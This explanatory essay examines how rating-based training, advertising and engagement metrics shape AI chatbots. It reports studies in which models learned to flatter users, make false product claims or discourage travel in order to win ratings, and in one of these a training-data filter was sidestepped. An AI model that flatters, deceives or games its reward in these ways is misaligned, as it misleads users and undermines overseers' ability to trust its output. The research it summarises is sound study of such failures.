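In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people read about an imaginary dispute and a reply that was either flattering or critical, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the flattering one. Telling people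 that the reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect.

People still preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value replies that protect their view of themselves as good people. Many did not recognize these replies as flattery and described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

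However, the alternative was quite harsh. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which might make anyone prefer flattery. A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), adds a neutral chatbot. After trying all three kinds, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

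Participants therefore chose the sycophantic chatbot about 2.4 times as often as the average of its two rivals. That is a much stronger preference than the 55 to 45 split in the worked example, although choosing a companion for further conversation differs from rating one reply. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two chatbots, so a company that trains a single model on everyone's ratings may give many people more flattery than they want.

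### How far this applies to deployed assistants

None of these experiments trained a deployed assistant on real users' ratings and then measured harm. Chai had real users, but it did not retrain its chatbot or look for harm. Williams and colleagues and El and Zou did both, but with simulated people. Cheng and colleagues measured effects on real people, but they produced the flattery through instructions instead of training. ChatGPT's April 2025 update comes closest to such a test, but OpenAI changed several things at once.

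The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. Williams and colleagues instructed some of them to reward harmful advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is far below 2%, and only some of those people would reward harmful replies. The sales result has been checked with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms the gain in appeal but does not show that they liked the false claims.

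Larger models could be more or less prone to this harm. Williams and colleagues saw similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still small. A more capable model may be better at identifying which users will reward manipulation. But it may also be more certain of the facts, and according to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, if a model almost never agrees with a false belief, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

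In DarkBench, GPT-4o flagged more replies than human raters did, but a grader that is equally strict before and after training can still detect a change. Using one model for several tasks is riskier. GPT-4o-mini simulated users in one of Williams and colleagues' scenarios, filtered the training data in some tests and judged the results, so a flaw in that model could affect all three.

### Remedies

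Developers could ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with a small model that advised simulated shoppers. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell, eventually below zero. The model learned, for instance, to claim falsely that a product had 8K resolution. It learned to say that the product lacked the feature when shoppers saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving their ratings.

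*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting such later judgments from real users. The method should work well for shopping, because buyers soon find out what the product can do. It may work less well for personal advice, because someone whom a chatbot talked out of apologizing may never learn that an apology could have saved the friendship, and may still be grateful for the advice a year later.

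A company could instead measure users' well-being separately and train on that. *Position* (2026) calls for models that serve well-being, but argues that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and would find it hard to turn them into training signals. There is little evidence yet on whether this approach works.

Williams and colleagues tested filtering the training data by having another model remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data helped less, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the standard safety tests, so a company using this method might have thought the problem was solved.

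Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In their worked example, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the scoring advantage of flattering replies, and it would keep the share of those replies at 20% however strong the training. They have not tested this minimal version, though earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The method needs software that can recognize agreement with a false belief, and in a quarrel between friends there may be no agreed truth to check against.

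Even a penalty that reduces flattery may not make it into the launched model, because the candidate with the weakest penalty will tend to do better in an A/B test if users like flattery.

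## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month plan. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI had published three weeks earlier, set out the principles the ads would follow. Few of the earlier cases left such a clear record of the original promises, which outsiders can compare with the later rules while the revenue is still growing.

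### From a last resort to a $2 billion business

In May 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" that postponed work on advertising, according to heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026. Altman's reason was that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*.

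Annualized revenue from ChatGPT ads had reached $100 million by March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. By the end of August it was $1 billion, and OpenAI was selling ads in more than 40 countries, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said it was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). She cautioned that the $3 billion figure extrapolates from a single peak day, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), so $2 billion is the better guide.

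That is about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year in November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026). Divided among the other 1.1 billion, $2 billion comes to about $1.80 per person a year, compared with $96 for a Go subscription. The comparison is rough, because Go subscribers see ads too and many free users do not, but it shows how much room OpenAI has to earn more from each free user by showing more ads or admitting advertisers who pay more.

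### Which promises have changed

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the rules at launch. The current rules are in *Ads in ChatGPT* and *Ad policies*, which the company keeps updating.

| Subject | At launch | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Ads do not influence them | Same promise |
| Conversations | Private from advertisers and never sold | Same promise |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Relevance and advertisers' bids both count |
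| Position | Below the answer, with a label | Also during image generation, as a test |
| Minors | Logged-in adults only; none on accounts thought to belong to under-18s | Same rule for accounts, but people who are not logged in can see ads |
| Sensitive topics | None near "sensitive or regulated topics" | None near personal health, mental health or politics; approved health, finance and legal advertisers allowed in the US |
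| Avoiding ads | Pay for a higher plan, or accept fewer free messages | Same choice |

The rule on sensitive topics has changed the most. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, according to Abmatic AI's *OpenAI Ads Policy*. In July it specified which health and finance businesses could apply. Legal services were still banned in August, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*. The rules of November 20 allow ads from licensed American lawyers, including those who handle immigration and personal injury cases. Search Engine Journal found that OpenAI had left the original wording in its February announcement, so someone who reads only that page will think the old rule still applies.

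OpenAI said at launch that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature", so widening the list of advertisers does not by itself break a promise. Its rules also limit the conversations in which an accepted advertiser's ads can appear. OpenAI may show a personal loan ad to someone comparing interest rates, but not to someone who describes serious financial hardship. Software has to tell the two apart, but a person in trouble may ask only where to borrow $2,000 by Friday. OpenAI can earn money when the software mistakes a sensitive conversation for an ordinary one, and loses some when it makes the opposite mistake. The company therefore faces a version of the choice Meta made when it capped how much revenue its scam enforcement could cost. The published rules give no error rate for this software.

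Search Engine Journal reports that the market research firm SE Ranking tested 50,006 commercial prompts in July, and about 26% returned an ad. Ordinary conversations presumably produce far fewer ads. The test included health-related shopping questions but not personal health conversations, so it cannot show whether OpenAI keeps ads out of those.

Age prediction was already a weak point in keeping ads from minors. It never moved Common Sense Media's testers, who posed as 13-year-olds, out of their adult accounts. Showing ads to people who are not logged in adds another weak point, because OpenAI has no account from which to estimate their age. OpenAI says these ads are suitable for all audiences, which limits what a child might see but is a weaker promise than showing children no ads.

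OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers, but if personalization is on, it can use past chats and ChatGPT's memory to choose ads. In February it promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it was offering "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means lists of particular people, such as a shop's past customers. It was also offering tools that track what people do after they see an ad. Whether custom audiences break the promise depends on how small a group an advertiser may choose, and the August announcement gives no minimum.

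### Hitzig's warning and OpenAI's reply

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a *New York Times* essay in February 2026 that the first ads would probably follow the company's principles. Hitzig worried about later versions, because a growing ad business would give OpenAI a stronger incentive to override its own rules. If Hitzig is right, the public can learn little about the risk by inspecting the first ads.

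The ten months since then only partly fit the prediction. OpenAI has loosened its limits on advertisers, ranking and logged-out users, but it has not loosened its promises about answers and private conversations, and it still bans political ads. No published internal document ties any of the changes to revenue, as one does for Meta's delay in making teenagers' accounts private. Better screening could also explain why OpenAI now accepts ads from a dentist it would have turned away in February.

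OpenAI's main defense is that ads fund access for people who can't pay. Friar said in Davos that the company's mission is "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)). This is a serious argument, since many users might otherwise get a worse model or a lower message limit. If a reply cost OpenAI half a cent, $1.80 a year would pay for about one reply a day.

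The company also argues that users' trust is worth more than ad revenue. In March it reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, though it published no figures. These measures would probably detect an irritating ad but would be less likely to detect a subtle bias in the answers, because users who did not notice the bias would go on trusting ChatGPT.

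On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's north star, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI had used "north star" to describe protecting users' trust. Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. He also wrote that the company should resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

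Time-discounted revenue is the value today of money the company expects to receive later. If Rₜ is the revenue in year t and r is the discount rate, it is

Σ Rₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ.

In principle this metric can protect trust. Suppose a new kind of ad would bring in $10 million now but drive away subscribers worth $15 million three years later. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth $11.3 million today, so OpenAI should reject the ad. At 15% it is worth only $9.9 million, and the ad goes ahead. But the calculation works only if someone forecasts the loss, and Brockman also told staff to plan about six months ahead instead of two years. Google's experiments with search ads found the same kind of delayed loss, which shorter tests had missed.

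OpenAI is under considerable pressure to earn more. Its revenue in November was about 20% below its internal target, which implies a gap of roughly $12.5 billion a year. To close that gap with ads alone, the company would have to increase its pre-holiday ad revenue about sevenfold. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining that the ads did not perform days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion pace. The obvious ways to satisfy advertisers would be more precise targeting and more prominent placement, and both would test the original principles.

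### What rivals have said

Anthropic ran a satirical campaign around the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", quoted in Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). Altman called the campaign "so clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run ads the way it depicted, LexisNexis (2026) reports. He added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the whole United States used Claude. That supports his point about access but doesn't show how ads affect an assistant. Anthropic went public in November and now has shareholders to satisfy, so its promise to keep ads out of Claude will also come under pressure.

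Google said in January 2026 that it had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, although it was already placing them in AI-written search results. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads in its other apps. A chatbot can therefore support an ad business without showing ads, which leaves users no ad label to notice. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which is closer to the arrangement OpenAI has ruled out.

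### When the ad is part of the answer

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built and tested a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the replies with unlabeled ads more highly. When they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

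This is one small experiment, and it did not test OpenAI's format, in which the ad appears separately under the answer, but it suggests why the separation matters. A company that A/B tested the versions on user ratings could end up choosing the hidden ads, and users would lose trust only if they found out. Disclosure protected people's ability to judge the chatbot but made it less popular, so the company has a commercial reason to make ad labels less conspicuous.

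### How each way of charging changes the incentive

Every reply uses computing power, which makes an assistant more expensive to run than a feed of other people's posts. Let m be the number of replies a user receives in a month and c the cost of each. The company's monthly profit from that user is then:

- with a flat fee F: F − cm
- with a fee p for each reply: (p − c)m
- with ads: (av − c)m, where a is the share of replies that carry an ad and v is the revenue from each ad.

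The table uses invented figures: a reply costs half a cent to produce, the flat fee is $20, the usage fee is one cent per reply, and each ad brings in five cents.

| How the company earns | 100 replies a month | 5,000 replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | +$19.50 | −$5.00 |
| Usage fee | +$0.50 | +$25.00 |
| Ads on 1 reply in 50 | −$0.40 | −$20.00 |
| Ads on 1 reply in 4 | +$0.75 | +$37.50 |

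Heavy users on a flat fee cost the company money, so the company has less reason to prolong use than a social network does. Usage fees reverse this incentive, because the company earns more when the assistant takes ten steps to do a job it could do in five. A flat plan with a usage allowance can create some of the same incentive. InternetUA reports that OpenAI warned subscribers in November that GPT-6.2 Astra would use up their allowances 40% faster, so heavy users would have to buy more or upgrade. At that rate, the same allowance covers about 71% as much work.

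Ad revenue depends more on the subject of a conversation than on its length. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours about philosophy costs OpenAI money and sees few ads, while someone choosing a mattress may be profitable within minutes. OpenAI also bars ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, so when its software recognizes such a conversation, the company pays for every reply and earns nothing from ads. This gives OpenAI an incentive to steer people toward shopping, for example by having ChatGPT offer to compare products nobody asked about. That could happen without any advertiser influencing an answer, if OpenAI preferred the version of the model that led to more ad revenue. Its promise to optimize answers for helpfulness should rule that out.

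OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and the cost of computing currently gives it a financial reason not to. That reason weakens as replies become cheaper. If the cost per reply in the example fell from half a cent to a tenth of a cent, the company would break even on the user who sees an ad on 1 reply in 50, and any further drop would make extra replies profitable. At a tenth of a cent, the company would also make $15 a month on the heavy subscriber, instead of losing $5.

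## Whether returning to a product shows that it helps the user

The companies' main defense is that encouraging people to use a product more does no harm if using it more is good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". The company counts return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

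### The case for trusting users

The argument that people return to a product because it helps them is most convincing for practical tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain lab results will probably see a doctor soon and find out whether the explanation was right. If it was wrong, they have less reason to come back. A company may learn more about what people need from millions of such judgments than from its staff's guesses. Adults may also use something simply because they enjoy it, and novelists aren't expected to prove that their books improve readers' health.

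Safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A chatbot that refuses a question about medication may leave someone without an answer, and a crisis number can feel like a dismissal to someone who wanted to talk. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress.

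A safeguard protects only the people who stay. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 10 of its 10,000 users a year, and a safeguard would reduce that to 6. A rival without safeguards harms 30 in 10,000. If a fifth of the users switch to the rival because the safeguard annoys them, 10.8 of the original 10,000 are harmed, which is more than without the safeguard. In this invented example, the safeguard increases the total harmed if more than one in six users switch.

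### Using an app more than one would choose

If people return only to products that help them, they should be content with how much they use those products. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed a program that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less.

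To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which people who are happy with their use would have little reason to do.

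By a self-control problem, Allcott and colleagues mean using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. They assume that the limits removed this excess completely, so its direct effect is 22 minutes a day. They then add the effect of habit, because using an app less now makes people want it less later. The payment results allow a rough version of the calculation. Each minute cut in one three-week period led to a cut of 19/56, or 0.34 minutes, in the next and 12/56, or 0.21, in the one after. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, a permanent cut of one minute eventually grows to

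1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + … ≈ 1.9 minutes,

and 22 minutes become about 42. The full model, which also allows for how well people foresee their own habits, gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use.

The measured 16% is more reliable than the modeled 31%. If habit amplifies the effect of the limits, that effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost motivation. However, most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave figures above 31%.

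Two results in *Digital addiction*, a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), partly support the companies. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can also use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it. The paper estimates the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

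### Users who would pay to have a platform switched off

Estimates like these usually depend on how much money people would want for giving up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that the answer changes completely if everyone quits together. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake:

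| Average value to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| If the study also asks other participating students to quit | $39 | $37 |
| If all participating students at the university quit together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative values mean that the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone, including themselves. Individually, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this.

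The first row of the table measures how much better off people are using the platform than not using it while others still do. The last row measures how much better off they are than if nobody used it. The difference between the two rows is the loss from being left out, which comes to $79 over four weeks for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. Someone may therefore return every day mainly to avoid that loss. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out is the most common reason people give for staying on a platform they wish they could switch off for everyone.

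The result is less certain for any one platform. When the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two platforms. A student might welcome a month off TikTok without wanting it to disappear permanently.

Map apps, which the researchers tested as a comparison, had a clearly positive value even if everyone lost access to them. An assistant that explains lab results is more like a map app than a social feed. But some people may use an assistant because their classmates or colleagues do, and the study did not test for that pressure.

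### What Twitter users said they wanted

Engagement can also mislead a company about what people want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compares two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose by predicting engagement, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order.

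Users wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so engagement was a passable measure of what people wanted overall but a poor one for political tweets.

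Asking people what they want has problems too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's ratings, which made the feed less angry. But the re-ranking mostly removed attacks on the reader's own side and left about as many on the other side as before.

### The OpenAI and MIT study

In the OpenAI and MIT study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a subject (a personal topic each day, a non-personal topic each day, or anything the person liked).

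The researchers let participants choose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to 28. At the end of the month, people who had talked longer were lonelier, socialized less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use.

These comparisons adjust for people's scores near the start, so heavy users' earlier loneliness does not explain the result. But someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot did no harm or helped a little.

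The randomly assigned differences had small and mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversation did.

If longer use does cause harm, comparing people with the same amount of use also leaves out any harm the engaging voice does by prolonging conversations. People talked with the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text.

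Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain the improvement.

### Taking the assistant away

To find out whether using AI assistants causes loneliness, researchers have to control how much people use them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked the main services.

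Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group with the long break, and people in that group also met others in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being and mood did not measurably change.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company, so an assistant may reduce people's contact with each other without being manipulative or even friendly. During the break, some people asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A user can return to ChatGPT because it does give good recipes, without noticing that they now talk to their relatives less.

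The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so those who earned $80 for giving up AI may have expected to feel better for it. More of the control group dropped out, though correcting for this gave similar results. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out those who value it most. People who spent more time on AI each day did not gain more from the break, so the result does not support a simple rule that more use means more harm.

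### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap was only 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people's sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

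About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that judged satisfaction by retention would count these people as satisfied users. The warmer versions of the chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the colder ones.

Other research has found benefits. Kirk and colleagues' warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, though less so as the weeks passed. Julian De Freitas, who led the study of manipulative farewells, also led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a controlled study that found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of Character.AI, links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but it is observational.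 These results can all be true if a companion relieves loneliness briefly but gradually replaces friends.

Choice may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026) reports on a 28-day ChatGPT trial. The first half of the title supports letting adults decide. The second half is awkward for the companies because it means using the product can change what people later choose.

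### What safeguards cost in the long run

A company may accept that a safeguard helps people and still fear losing them. Instagram's growth team predicted that private accounts would drive users away, but a forecast is weaker evidence than an experiment. When Facebook sent fewer notifications in a year-long experiment, use eventually rose, although Facebook was testing the notifications' relevance rather than their safety.

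Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that short tests exaggerate how much restraint lowers users' ratings. A company that compared the warmer and colder versions after one session would see a gap in ratings almost three times as large as the one after twenty. These ratings cannot show how many people would have left, though, because the study required them to keep talking.

Two weeks without ChatGPT did not clearly reduce later use. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study said they used AI less afterwards, but account data from the 326 who shared it showed no significant difference between the groups. That sample may have been too small to detect a moderate drop.

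Some safeguards permanently reduce use because they are designed to. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were still reducing use after 12 weeks, which would lower a platform's ad revenue. OpenAI added reminders to take a break in August 2025, but its announcement includes no figures on how they affect use. No company appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned a safeguard in an AI assistant and tracked usage for a year.

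### When engagement is a fair guide

Engagement is a fair guide to whether a product helps its users when they can soon tell whether it worked and could easily stop using it if it didn't. This is true of map apps and of much of what people ask an assistant to do. Engagement is a worse guide for personal advice, because users may never learn what better advice would have done for them and tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. It also doesn't measure harm to people other than the user, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered.

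Measuring return visits instead of time spent removes the reward for dragging out a conversation, but people also return out of habit or fear of missing out. An average can also rise while a minority of users does badly, as the uneven results on phone use show.

Allcott and colleagues suggest a better test, whether people would choose a feature in advance. Users would keep an entertaining feature and remove an addictive one, but an A/B test of engagement cannot distinguish them because both increase time spent. A company could ask people on Sunday how they want its chatbot to behave in the coming week, and compare their answers with what keeps them talking on Wednesday night. If the two differ, respect for adults' choices is a reason to follow what they said on Sunday. This argument is weaker for teenagers, who may not yet know how much use is good for them.
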